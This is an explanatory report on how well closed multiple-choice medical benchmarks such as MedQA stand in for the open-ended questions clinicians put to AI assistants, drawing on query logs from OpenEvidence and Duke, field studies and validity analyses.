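# Closed medical question-answering benchmarks as a proxy for clinicians' real questions

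## Closed medical benchmarks and how they are scored

A closed medical benchmark is a fixed set of multiple-choice medical questions with an answer key that marks one choice per question as correct. Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use these benchmarks to compare models. The best known is MedQA, whose questions are in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which American doctors must pass to practice. Companies quote MedQA scores when they announce a new model.

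Unlike an exam writer, a doctor who types a question into an AI system at work supplies no answer options, may leave out facts, and might accept any of several answers. Such a question is open-ended, so the model has to answer in free text. Many clinicians now ask questions this way. OpenEvidence, a US company that runs a medical chatbot for doctors, had 1.12 million verified American clinicians as users in September 2026, and its founder Daniel Nadler said it received more than 40 million queries in 30 days, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*.

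For closed tests to be a useful proxy, it is enough that models that rank higher on them also give better answers to the questions these clinicians ask. A model that scores 95% on MedQA doesn't have to be right 95% of the time on a hospital ward, as long as it is reliably more useful there than a model that scores 85%.

### The four datasets

Researchers in this field often use four sets of closed questions. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022) combined all four with some questions from the public in one collection to test Google's models. The items in the table are invented to show the style of each set.

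| Dataset | Source | Test questions | Choices | Invented item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | US licensing exams, real and mock | 1,273 | 4 | A 58-year-old woman has had muscle cramps for two weeks. A month ago she started a drug for high blood pressure. Her blood pressure is 134/82 mm Hg and her serum potassium is 2.9 mEq/L. Which of the following drugs is the most likely cause? (A) Lisinopril (B) Spironolactone (C) Chlorthalidone (D) Losartan. Key: C |
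| MedMCQA | Indian entrance exams for postgraduate training | 6,150 | 4 | The antidote for heparin overdose is: (A) Vitamin K (B) Protamine sulfate (C) Naloxone (D) Flumazenil. Key: B |
| PubMedQA | Titles and abstracts of research articles | 500 | yes, no, maybe | Does early walking shorten the hospital stay after hip replacement? (With an abstract: 120 patients, mean stay 3.1 days with early walking and 4.4 days without, p = 0.01.) Key: yes |
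| MMLU, six medical subjects | Practice and course questions found online | 1,089 | 4 | Which nerve carries motor fibers to the diaphragm? (A) Vagus (B) Accessory (C) Intercostal (D) Phrenic. Key: D |

For MedQA, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, gathered 12,723 English questions that were free to read online and kept a tenth of them as the test set. (The dataset also has two Chinese parts, which the scores discussed here leave out.) For copyright reasons, they deleted one wrong option, or distractor, at random from each English question. That left four options, so a blind guess is right 25% of the time. In a sample of 100 questions, 98 were built on a vignette, a short patient case that supplies the facts needed for the answer. The paper's subtitle describes the dataset as "open domain", which means that no supporting text comes with the questions,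 but the questions themselves are closed.

MedMCQA is far larger than MedQA, with 193,155 questions across 21 subjects (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022). Its questions average about 13 words, compared with 117 for MedQA's English questions. The training set consists of mock exam questions, and the test set consists of official questions from one of the two entrance exams. *Medmarks* (2026), an open-source suite of medical tests, still includes the dataset and describes it as a test of both recall and reasoning.

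Unlike the other benchmarks, PubMedQA gives the model a text to read. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) took research articles whose titles are questions, removed the conclusion from each abstract, and asked for a yes, no or maybe answer based on the rest. The benchmark therefore mostly tests reading of study results. A program that always answered "yes" would have scored about 55%, and a single human annotator scored 78%.

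*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a general test with 57 subjects, from law to mathematics. Students collected its 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources. The Google team chose six subjects as medically relevant: anatomy, clinical knowledge, college biology, college medicine, medical genetics and professional medicine. The professional medicine questions come from the USMLE, so they test much the same thing as MedQA.

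All of these questions have one agreed answer, partly because questions without one were filtered out. Pal and colleagues dropped questions that had no best answer or depended on an image or a table. PubMedQA's two annotators excluded articles whose question could not be answered yes, no or maybe, and those on which they still disagreed after discussion. This filtering is sensible if the aim is an unambiguous answer key, but it also removes the kind of question on which two competent doctors might differ, which clinicians still face when treating patients.

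### From prompt to rank

To score a model on the invented MedQA item about the woman with cramps, a program first turns the item into a prompt, the text that goes into the model, which contains the vignette, the question, the four lettered options, and an instruction on how to answer. In the procedure of Hendrycks and colleagues, the prompt opens with a line saying that multiple-choice questions on the subject follow, may then show up to five solved examples, and ends with the word "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text, and the program takes the most probable letter as the model's choice.

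Newer models usually write out some reasoning first, and the program then has to find the letter in the text. For its public leaderboard, *MedQA* (2026), Vals AI asked models to end with "Answer:" and a letter. Cohere's Command R+ had trouble with this format and sometimes left out the letter. Vals AI wrote a script to catch other formats and checked the remaining answers by hand, but the model's listed score is still 2.65%, roughly a tenth of what guessing would score, so it can't reflect medical knowledge alone.

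The rest is arithmetic. If the letter matches the key, the model gets one point, and otherwise it gets none, however good the reasoning or however close the miss. Accuracy is the number of points divided by the number of questions:

accuracy = (questions where the chosen letter equals the key) / (all questions)

A leaderboard ranks models by this score. On the Vals AI list of April 2026, OpenAI's o1 came first with 96.52% and GPT 5.1 second with 96.38%. The test had 2,000 questions, so the gap between them was about three questions.

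Developers like the format because no doctor has to read the answers, thousands of questions take little time to mark, and two people with the same outputs and the same key will get the same score. Hendrycks and colleagues made a test that was simple to evaluate because free text is "notoriously difficult to evaluate". Evaluating free text took more work in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, for which Singhal, Tu and colleagues at Google (2023) drew on a pool of 15 physicians in three countries and had at least three raters judge each answer in their new rating experiments.

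Even when marking is repeatable, a model's score depends on how the tester asks the questions. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast has two entries on the Vals AI list, 92.08% with reasoning switched on and 76.03% with it off. Testers can also let a model try several times. For Med-PaLM 2, the Google team used a method called ensemble refinement, in which the model produced 11 reasoned answers to a question, then read them and wrote a refined answer 33 times, and the most frequent final choice counted. Because this takes so many runs of the model, they used it only on the multiple-choice tests. They also trained a variant of the model on only multiple-choice questions, and it did better on those tests. Scores obtained with such methods describe a system tuned for exams, and a doctor who types in a question will normally get an answer from a system set up differently.

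### MedQA scores from 2020 to 2026

The best system that Jin and colleagues tried on the English part of MedQA in 2020 scored 36.7%, not far above chance. People who take the real exam need about 60% to pass, according to *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023). Models first exceeded that score at the end of 2022, when Google's Flan-PaLM reached 67.6%, more than 17 points above the previous record. By May 2023, the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored 86.1% and Med-PaLM 2 had scored 86.5%.

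After that the room ran out. The top entry on the Vals AI list in April 2026 was still o1, a model whose preview version dates from September 2024, and Vals AI has archived the test because nearly all recent models score above 95%. (Its figures are not strictly comparable with the older ones. Vals AI drew its 2,000 questions at random from the whole of MedQA, and the standard test set has only 1,273. GPT-3.5 has 58.47% on this list and 60.2% in the Google paper, which puts it on either side of the pass mark.)

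In September 2026, Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that the company's new model, Darwin, had scored 100% on MedQA. OpenEvidence had made a similar claim a year earlier, in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model*, but that claim was about the licensing exam itself, not the MedQA dataset.

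Darwin answered all 660 questions correctly, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*. That is about half the size of the standard test set, and the article does not explain how the company chose the questions. OpenEvidence ran the comparison itself. In the same test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%, or two, five and six wrong answers. Answers are scored by whether they match the answer key, so a model that scores 100% has also matched the key on any question where the key is wrong.

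Only Darwin achieved the perfect score, and most OpenEvidence users will not use it. It is a research preview, open to institutional partners and researchers. The new default for ordinary clinical questions is Osler, a different model that answers in under five seconds.

OpenEvidence cautioned in its blog post that the benchmarks test models working alone, while doctors use these tools to aid their own judgment, so an answer is good "if it helps a physician make a better decision". It attributed this standard to a 2026 paper by Feng and colleagues, most likely *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI*, which came with a public benchmark.

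### How people grade free text

A question without answer options can't be scored by matching a letter, so someone has to judge the answer. One method is rubric grading, in which a grader scores the answer against a written list of points to include or avoid. Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient on lithium can take ibuprofen for back pain. A rubric might give points for warning that ibuprofen can raise lithium levels, suggesting another painkiller, and advising the doctor to check the lithium level if the patient takes both. It might subtract points for calling the combination safe without monitoring. An answer can therefore earn partial credit, which is impossible on MedQA. However, someone must write the rubric, and another expert might have written a different one.

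A rubric can also use the same headings for every question. In 2022, the Google team had clinicians rate long answers to questions from the public on points such as agreement with scientific consensus and risk of harm. The raters judged that only 61.9% of Flan-PaLM's answers agreed with the consensus, compared with 92.9% of answers written by clinicians, even though Flan-PaLM had just set the MedQA record. The team then used a small number of examples to tune the model to write better answers, and called the result Med-PaLM. The share of answers that agreed with the consensus rose to 92.6%, but the 2023 paper gives Med-PaLM's MedQA score as 67.2%, practically unchanged from Flan-PaLM's.

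Two versions of one model did equally well on the closed test but scored 30 points apart on free text. This is early and fairly clear evidence that the two kinds of test can give different results. But it comes from only 140 questions, none of them from clinicians, and from two models that differed mainly in training meant to improve their free-text answers. The two kinds of test might well agree more closely for models that differ in medical knowledge.

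The other way to score answers is pairwise comparison, in which a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A model's score is the share of comparisons it wins. Raters don't need a list of points, and they can often choose between two good answers that would both pass a rubric. But the better of two answers may still be bad. Singhal and colleagues used this design in 2023 with 1,066 medical questions from the public. Physicians preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to those of other physicians on eight of nine criteria, and judged that the model's answers better reflected medical consensus in 72.9% of cases. The physicians who wrote the competing answers had no time limit and could look things up, but they were writing for lay readers, with no particular patient or clinic in mind.

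Both methods take a lot of expert time, so many researchers use an LLM judge instead. This is a language model that receives the question, one or more answers, and usually a rubric, and returns a score or a preference. It can grade thousands of free-text answers for close to the price of a multiple-choice test. But its judgments are also model output, so they need to be checked against doctors' judgments before anyone relies on them.

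## Field studies and logs of the questions clinicians ask

Whether closed benchmarks can stand in for clinicians' questions depends partly on what clinicians ask, which researchers have studied since at least the 1980s. Some sat in on consultations, some interviewed doctors after the patient had left, and others handed out forms. AI assistants have made collecting questions much easier because they store every query, so the newer records are far larger. But these records contain only what somebody typed, whereas an observer in the room could also note questions the doctor never looked up.

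### Studies from before AI assistants

Much of the older work uses a scheme that Ely and colleagues published in the BMJ in 2000, in *A taxonomy of generic clinical questions*. It swaps the details of a question for letters, so that many different questions reduce to one form, such as "What is the drug of choice for condition y?" The scheme has 64 of these forms, on four levels. The top level has six categories: diagnosis, treatment, management, epidemiology, nonclinical questions and a remainder. (This description comes from *What are the primary care physicians and cardiologists talking about?*, a Brazilian study of telemedicine that used the scheme.)

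Ely's group counted questions as clinical only if they were about medical knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and journals, and excluded questions about a patient's own data, which the medical record would answer. The group developed its taxonomy by watching family doctors, and it fits other specialties less well. The pediatricians in *Information resource preferences by general pediatricians in office settings* had questions about how to classify diseases and where to find the best and latest care, and the taxonomy had no specific match for either.

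Del Fiol, Workman and Gorman systematically reviewed the field studies in *Clinical questions raised by clinicians at the point of care* (2014) and found that clinicians have about one question for every two patients. Albarqouni, Hoffmann and colleagues, summarizing this literature in *Role of professional networks on social media in addressing clinical questions* (2019), note that doctors never pursue around half of those questions and often don't find a satisfactory answer when they do. A Portuguese family doctor has about 19 appointments a day, according to Viegas Dias, Jasmins and colleagues in *Clinical questions in primary care* (2022). At these rates, she would have nine or ten questions a day and not pursue four or five of them.

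Across 11 studies with 7,012 questions, the review found that 34% of questions were about treatment and 24% were about diagnosis. The questions were repetitive, with 30% of the question types covering 80% of the questions.

Albarqouni and colleagues found a similar pattern in a less formal setting. They reviewed three weeks of posts from early 2018 in GPs Down Under, a closed Facebook group for general practitioners in Australia and New Zealand. Of 1,060 posts, 204 contained a clinical question. Treatment made up 43% of these and diagnosis 29%, and 14 question types covered 81% of the total. One GP asked how to treat *H. pylori*, a stomach infection, after a first course of drugs had failed. Another asked whether anti-inflammatory painkillers were safe for a diabetic woman with early signs of kidney damage. This repetition helps people who build tests, since a few dozen question forms would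 cover most of what family doctors ask.

Both the Facebook study and the Portuguese one separate background questions, which ask for general knowledge about a disease or treatment, from foreground questions, which ask for something specific enough to act on. In the Facebook group, 85% of questions were foreground. In Lisbon, Viegas Dias and colleagues had 31 doctors at two practices write down the questions that arose during four days of appointments, and 74 of the 206 valid questions (36%) were foreground. Part of the gap may come from who took part, since doctors with less than ten years' experience asked 99 of the 132 background questions. Doctors may also be more willing to write a background question on an anonymous form than to post it in a Facebook group with roughly 5,800 colleagues.

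The Lisbon study's results are the most favorable to closed tests. The researchers looked for answers themselves and found one online for 191 of the 206 questions, nearly always in a standard clinical reference such as UpToDate. The median search took four minutes. So most of what these doctors wanted to know was already written down, and a multiple-choice exam can sample that kind of knowledge fairly well.

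The foreground questions had less clear-cut answers. The references backed their answer with a strong recommendation for only 11 of the 74 questions. Another 18 answers came with a weak or conditional recommendation, and the rest had no rating or contained several recommendations. Many of these questions would be hard to turn into exam questions with exactly one correct option.

Doctors also leave a lot out of their questions. Teachers of evidence-based medicine want a question to name four things: the population, the intervention, the comparison and the outcome. "In adults with a kidney stone, does tamsulosin speed up its passage compared with placebo?" has all four. Brian, Orlov and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the impact of clinical librarians on clinical questions during inpatient rounds*, had an observer follow hospital teams in Chicago on 50 days of ward rounds. A clinical librarian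 joined the rounds on half of those days and looked things up on a tablet. Another librarian, who did not know which days those were, then scored one question per day from 0 to 12 for how fully it stated the four parts. The mean score was 6.28 with a librarian on the round and 2.63 without.

The observer had picked the most complete question of each day, so an ordinary one would probably have scored even lower. "Should we scan her?" is a good question at the bedside, because the team has just heard the case. A chatbot that receives only those four words doesn't have the details of the case.

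### The 2026 study of OpenEvidence queries

In *Clinician Use of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Clinical Information Platform*, published in JAMA on October 15, 2026, Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues analyzed about 271 million queries that 952,008 verified US clinicians sent to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. Over that period, monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 and average monthly queries per user rose from 18 to 39.5, according to Yesil (2026) in *950,000 Clinicians Rely on AI for Treatment Decisions*. Physicians sent 63.5% of the queries.

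The researchers used a large language model to label 38.8 million queries by clinical purpose and topic, because there were too many for people to read. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes the labeling, and the number of queries comes from Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026).

In work of this kind, researchers first write a codebook, which lists and defines the categories. A program then sends a language model the codebook with one query at a time and counts the categories the model returns. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps for a similar log at Duke University's hospitals. A physician led the writing of the codebook, using 500 randomly chosen prompts, and the team checked it on a further sample. The team then froze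 the codebook, and the model labeled each distinct prompt once.

Among the OpenEvidence queries from physicians, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions. Treatment and management made up 33.1% of the total, drug information 14.1% and diagnosis 13.9%. (The last three add up to more than 51.9%, so the drug queries presumably count as looking something up and not as making a decision.)

Yesil lists the automated labeling as a limitation of the study, and some of the categories are hard to tell apart. A doctor who types "apixaban dose 82yo cr 1.6" wants to know how much of a blood thinner to give an old patient with weak kidneys, and a model could reasonably file that under treatment or drug information. A different codebook might shift several points between those two categories, but it seems less likely to move many such queries into diagnosis.

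If the labels are roughly right, physicians ask OpenEvidence about treatment more than twice as often as about diagnosis. Iamedicale argues in *OpenEvidence* (2026) that most published evaluations concern diagnosis and USMLE-style exams, so the reliability of these tools on treatment and dosing remains largely unknown.

However, the mismatch is weaker evidence against using closed tests to rank models than it seems. A model that knows more medicine will probably do better on questions about both diagnosis and treatment. A different mix of questions would change the ranking only if some models were relatively better at diagnosis and others at treatment, and a count of queries doesn't show whether they are.

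The low share for diagnosis may also be particular to OpenEvidence. KevinMD's *Doctors using AI are not being replaced by it* (2026) reports that on another medical reference tool, open to more than 13 million providers worldwide, roughly 40% of AI searches were for information about diagnoses and 18% asked for an overview of a condition. Some of the gap could come from definitions, because "information about diagnoses" might include reading up on a disease the doctor has already identified, which the JAMA team could have labeled differently. But the gap between 14% and 40% is large, and the tools may attract different questions.

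The share of queries about a field other than the physician's own ranged from 35% for oncologists to 88% for emergency physicians. The 88% may partly reflect how the queries were classified. Emergency physicians routinely treat heart attacks, asthma and broken hips, and if the model classifies those topics under cardiology, pulmonology and orthopedics, nearly everything they ask falls outside their specialty by definition. This explanation applies less readily to the oncologists' 35%.

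*When the answer will be there* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) points out that clinicians who ask about an unfamiliar field are the least able to recognize a wrong answer. Accuracy on a closed test does not measure how plausible the errors are.

Three of the JAMA paper's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses content to the company, according to Iamedicale. These ties are a reason for caution about the headline numbers, which come from the company's own records. They seem less of a worry for the mix of questions, because the company has no obvious interest in reporting a low share of diagnosis questions. Patel and colleagues studied only use and did not test whether the answers were right or whether patients did better.

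### Queries on other systems

In *Physician Use of Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tang and colleagues (2025) analyzed 106,942 queries that 989 physicians, most of them in China, typed into general-purpose chatbots between August 2023 and April 2024. The physicians used a website that gave them free access to models such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Medical research accounted for 60.2% of the queries, mainly editing, translation and data analysis. About a quarter of the queries were unrelated to health care, including requests for recipes and poems.

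The clinical practice category made up only 12.25% of queries, and more than half of that was basic medical science, such as how iron metabolism relates to ferroptosis, a form of cell death. Clinical medicine, medication and surgical technique together made up about 5% of all queries.

The sample is unusual in that nearly half of the participants were under 25, so many were probably still in training. Qiu and colleagues also suspect that the models of the time discouraged doctors from asking clinical questions because they handled patients with several conditions poorly. Models have improved a great deal since early 2024, so the share of clinical questions may well be higher now.

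Surveys can reach people who don't appear in a single company's log. The American Medical Association found that the share of physicians who used AI rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024, mostly for help with documentation, according to *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* (Bagla, 2026). The share has since passed 80%, according to *Doctors are embracing AI, with reservations*.

In August and September 2025, Bagla also surveyed all 70 hospitalists (clinicians who look after inpatients) at one academic hospital in Atlanta. Of the 54 who replied, 36 used AI in their clinical work. Of those 36, 28 named OpenEvidence as their platform and four named ChatGPT. Thirty-one used AI to draw up a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings, and 31 used it to choose tests or treatments.

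Diagnosis and treatment are level in this survey, unlike in the JAMA figures. Both results can be right, because the survey counts people while a log counts queries. A doctor who asks about a diagnosis once a month and about treatment every day adds one to each total in the survey. The log is the better guide to the questions a model would receive on an average day.

Assistants inside the electronic health record get a different kind of request. At Duke, Yeh and colleagues analyzed 80,465 requests to Scout, a system that searches one patient's record and cites it in its replies. Users asked Scout to summarize or synthesize information in 40.4% of requests, retrieve something in 15.9%, draft or transform text in 15.7%, evaluate or work something out from the record in 14.7%, and extract data in a structured form in 10.9%. They wanted a direct answer in only 21.8% of requests, and in most of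 the rest they wanted narratives, tables or clinical notes.

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes similar requests in a smaller deployment. Summarizing was the most common opening request, at 29.5%, and nearly all the others were for retrieval, differential diagnosis or note writing.

Ely's definition of a clinical question excluded questions that the patient's record could answer. That was sensible in 2000, because doctors couldn't look up a patient's last potassium result in a textbook. The Duke log now consists entirely of such questions, and 92.5% of them served direct patient care.

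How much this matters for closed tests depends on how people use the scores. Someone comparing models' grasp of medicine can ignore Duke's log, but a hospital that picks a record assistant by its MedQA score has a bigger problem, because no MedQA question tests whether a model can read through years of notes and correctly choose what to leave out.

### What real queries look like

The woman with muscle cramps in the invented MedQA item had low potassium after starting a blood pressure drug. Her doctor can see on the chart that she takes chlorthalidone, and probably knows that it lowers potassium. The doctor might type "k 2.9 on chlorthalidone stop or just replace, ok to switch to losartan". This query is also invented, but all of its features appear in the records.

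The query's most serious problem is that it omits the woman's kidney function, heart rhythm and other drugs, all of which a good reply depends on. Doctors may leave out such details because they seem obvious, as on the Chicago ward rounds. Qiu and colleagues suggest that physicians also hesitate to give patient details to a third-party system, even anonymously, and that typing in a full history is too much work.

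Some queries don't require information about a patient. One of the hospitalists in Atlanta gave the example "causes of false-positive urine drug screen", which a plain list would answer.

Clinicians' questions can be so short that their meaning is unclear. In *Analysis of clinical uncertainties by health professionals and patients*, researchers sorted clinicians' questions about the treatment of schizophrenia by phrasing, and they needed one category for ill-defined queries and another for statements. One clinician had written only "Old versus. atypical antipsychotic". This names two classes of drug, but the clinician could have been asking about relapse, side effects or cost. In the Lisbon study, researchers discarded only 16 of 238 questions as incomplete or miswritten, but doctors had written those questions for researchers to read. Queries that doctors type between patients may be rougher.

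Doctors also ask several questions at once. One GP in the Facebook group described a painless lump on a patient's palate, asked what caused it, and then suggested a cause. Another asked how many colleagues started with diet for mild high blood pressure and, if they did, whether their advice was general or specific. At Duke, 93.2% of the prompts that users had saved to a library contained instructions with several parts, as did 65.8% of other prompts that they reused for several patients and 31.7% of the rest. That works out to about half of all requests. A model can get part of such a request right, and a grader then has to decide how much credit to give.

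Other questions have answers that depend on where the doctor works. The GP whose patient still had *H. pylori* said the failed treatment was Nexium Hp7, a combination pack sold in Australia, and the next step depends on which drugs a GP there can prescribe. Eleven of the 204 Facebook questions asked what other doctors do in practice. One clinician in the schizophrenia study wanted to know how to access the best counseling, and one user of the smaller record assistant asked for a drug reimbursement protocol. A model with extensive medical knowledge could still fail on all of these, because the answers are in local price lists and referral rules.

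A query may also come three or four messages into a conversation and, like "And if she's pregnant?", make no sense without the earlier ones. Users of the smaller record assistant often had several exchanges with it and changed their purpose along the way. Ben Long, a doctor in Mississippi, told The New York Times that he had first used OpenEvidence mainly for factual questions but now regarded it as "a consultant, a thought partner".

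The published data contain little information about follow-up messages. In the study of the smaller assistant, researchers classified only the first message of each conversation. Scout treated every request separately, so its log has no follow-ups. Feng and colleagues removed follow-up messages from their benchmark of OpenEvidence queries, along with requests for translation and documentation.

Many messages are not questions. Editing and translation for medical research made up more than 40% of what the physicians in Qiu's study typed. OpenEvidence also writes patient handouts and letters requesting insurers' approval for a treatment. In *MedArena* (2026), which compares models on clinicians' own queries, only about a third of the queries were about medical knowledge and evidence.

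### Questions and context missing from the logs

Logs record only the questions that somebody types. Before AI assistants, doctors pursued only about half of their questions, and logs omit any question that a doctor still doesn't pursue today. They also omit what Albarqouni and colleagues call "unknown unknowns", the questions that a doctor did not realize were there to ask.

Judging by the Chicago rounds, the number of questions doctors voice depends a good deal on how easy it is to ask. The teams asked a median of five questions a day with a librarian present and three without. They could also send the librarian questions through an online form, but nobody did. A chatbot on a phone is probably more like having the librarian present than like using the form, so doctors may now ask things they used to let pass. The rise from 18 to 39.5 monthly queries per OpenEvidence user is consistent with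 that, but it is equally consistent with users moving their questions over from Google or UpToDate, and the log data can't distinguish between these explanations.

The logs also omit people who do not use the system. A third of the hospitalists in Atlanta used no AI in clinical work, and most of those said they preferred other resources such as PubMed, a database of medical research. OpenEvidence's physician users differ considerably from the profession as a whole. Relative to share of the workforce, the usage ratio was 2.00 for oncologists and hematologists, 0.24 for radiologists, and 2.54 for doctors within ten years of graduation. The 33.1% for treatment is therefore an average over a group in which recent graduates and cancer specialists are overrepresented. The mix of questions could differ at a hospital with a different staff.

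Clinicians' written questions can also leave out context that the clinician knew. Yeh and colleagues report that reviewers at Duke could not reliably tell from a request which phase of care the patient was in. In Lisbon, the researchers rewrote doctors' questions into a standard format before searching for answers. Because the doctors had submitted their questions on anonymous forms, the researchers could not check with them that the new versions kept the original meaning.

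Anyone who grades a model's answers to old queries also has to imagine the patient, and two graders may imagine different ones. If the woman with low potassium also takes digoxin, a heart drug that becomes more dangerous when potassium falls, an answer that seemed adequate becomes a poor one.

Each system also affects what people ask it. Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment, so the near absence of such questions from Duke's log is weak evidence that the doctors had none. Questions also vary by device. In the Chinese data, 26.4% of queries from phones were clinical, compared with 10.7% from computers, perhaps because doctors use phones on the ward and computers when working on manuscripts.

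In the same data, the share of health-related queries also rose as users gained experience, from 60% to 78% over the first 15% of their queries, so a log from the month after a launch may look quite different from one taken a year later.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark has a related problem because clinicians may send certain kinds of question to a specialized medical tool and take the rest elsewhere. If they do, queries from OpenEvidence and ChatGPT would differ even if the same doctors had written both sets.

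## What an exam score can and cannot show about a model

Clinicians' questions look little like exam questions, but that alone doesn't make exams a bad guide. Regulators rely on the licensing exam even though it is also unlike a day on a hospital ward. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Sun, Gibbons and colleagues (2025) imagine a medical practice hiring a junior doctor, Dr. Alex Ivy ("Dr. A.I."), who has excellent USMLE results. If Dr. Ivy were human, those results would be very informative, mostly because the practice could take so much else about a human doctor for granted.

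### Exam scores in people

American doctors must earn a medical degree and pass the USMLE. British students sit a multiple-choice knowledge test and a separate assessment in which they respond to scenarios from practice. Doctors also complete years of mandatory experience, as *How Can the Clinical Aptitude of AI Assistants Be Assayed?* points out. The written exam therefore has a fairly narrow purpose, which is to check the knowledge of people whose practical skills other doctors have already observed.

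Knowledge and practical skill also tend to go together in people, partly because students learn much of their medicine while looking after patients. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) studied 150,907 patients of 1,744 physicians in Pennsylvania hospitals. When a physician's score was one standard deviation higher, the patient's odds of dying in the hospital were 6% lower, after adjustment for differences between patients, physicians and hospitals. About 2.7% of the patients died, so this is one to two fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The study came from the National Board of Medical Examiners, which controls access to the exam's data and has an interest in the result.

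Other evidence on doctors is mixed. In Britain, poor results in postgraduate exams predicted later professional sanctions, according to *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance*. But *Decoupling the United States Medical Licensing Examinations (USMLEs) From the Medical Curriculum* cites a systematic review that found minimal correlation between USMLE scores and measures such as supervisors' ratings. Exam scores seem to predict how well doctors treat patients, but only weakly.

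### From people to models

A model with a high exam score has no medical degree and no supervisors who watched it work. Its practical skill can also fall short of its knowledge, because developers can train it directly on exam questions. Google's Flan-PaLM and Med-PaLM scored nearly the same on MedQA, but their free-text answers received very different ratings.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, describe this problem in terms of measurement invariance, a condition that a test must meet before anyone can compare scores between groups. If X is the test score, ξ the underlying ability and g the group, the condition is

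F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

where F is the distribution of scores. In words, two test-takers with the same ability should have the same chance of any given score, whichever group they belong to. Suppose a doctor and a model give equally good advice on treatment, but the doctor would score 75% on MedQA and the model 97%. The test then isn't invariant between them, and it would be a mistake to conclude from the scores that the model is the better clinician.

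A test used only to rank models doesn't need a comparison with doctors, but it must work the same way for every model. Sühr and colleagues doubt that it does when developers have tuned models to different degrees on different data. They accept that benchmarks can produce stable rankings. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image collections, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed the same. But they say this stability holds only for models trained on the same data, and companies that sell medical AI don't share their training data with each other.

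There is, however, some evidence that abilities cluster in models too. Sun and colleagues cite an analysis of language models on 27 tasks in which three underlying factors accounted for 82% of the variation in performance. Sühr and colleagues suspect that correlations between benchmarks may mostly reflect how much computation went into training, but the reason might not matter much for ranking. If larger models were better at everything, MedQA would rank a large and a small model correctly even if it measured little besides size. It would help less in choosing between two large models with different tuning, which is closer to the choice a hospital faces.

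### Testing MedQA against patient records

In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025), Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues argue that researchers should check medical benchmarks the way psychologists check their tests. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only about half of the benchmark papers discussed validity.

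Alaa and colleagues start from three traditional kinds of validity. A test has content validity if its questions represent the whole field it is meant to cover. A prescribing test with questions only about antibiotics would lack it. A test has criterion validity if its scores agree with an outside measure of the performance that matters. MedQA would have it if models' scores predicted how often they diagnosed actual patients correctly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. If MedQA measures diagnostic reasoning, models that rank higher on it should also rank higher at diagnosing patients, but they needn't be better at summarizing records. Many psychologists now treat the first two kinds as evidence for the third.

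*Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) adds structural validity, which is whether the way individual results are combined into a score fits the concept being measured. MedQA gives every question the same weight, so recommending a fatal dose lowers a model's score no more than failing to recognize a rare syndrome. Japan's medical licensing exam includes options that a doctor must never choose. Sun and colleagues note that GPT-4 passed that exam, but that language models sometimes picked the prohibited options.

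To test criterion validity, Alaa's team used records from a large academic medical center. They translated the correct answer to each MedQA question, a drug or a diagnosis, into a standard medical code. They then searched for 10 doctors' progress notes that listed the same drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan", and tested whether models could reach the doctor's decision from the rest of the case. The first three columns of figures in the table are theirs. The last is calculated from those three and is approximate.

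| Model | MedQA | Matched notes | Notes, where the MedQA answer was right | Notes, where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

Alaa and colleagues compared the second and third columns of figures and concluded that MedQA predicts real performance poorly, because models were only a little more accurate on notes whose matched question they had answered correctly than on the notes overall. The last column is more favorable to MedQA. Four of the seven models were more than twice as accurate on notes whose matched question they had answered correctly as on the others. MedQA therefore did contain information about which topics a model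 could handle, though this may be partly because common conditions are easier in both settings.

Across these seven models, the ranking on MedQA had almost no relation to the ranking on real notes. The rank correlation between the MedQA and notes columns, which runs from -1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order), is about -0.04. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, but leaving it out raises the correlation only to about 0.12. With so few models, though, a true correlation as high as 0.7 could produce a result this low by chance.

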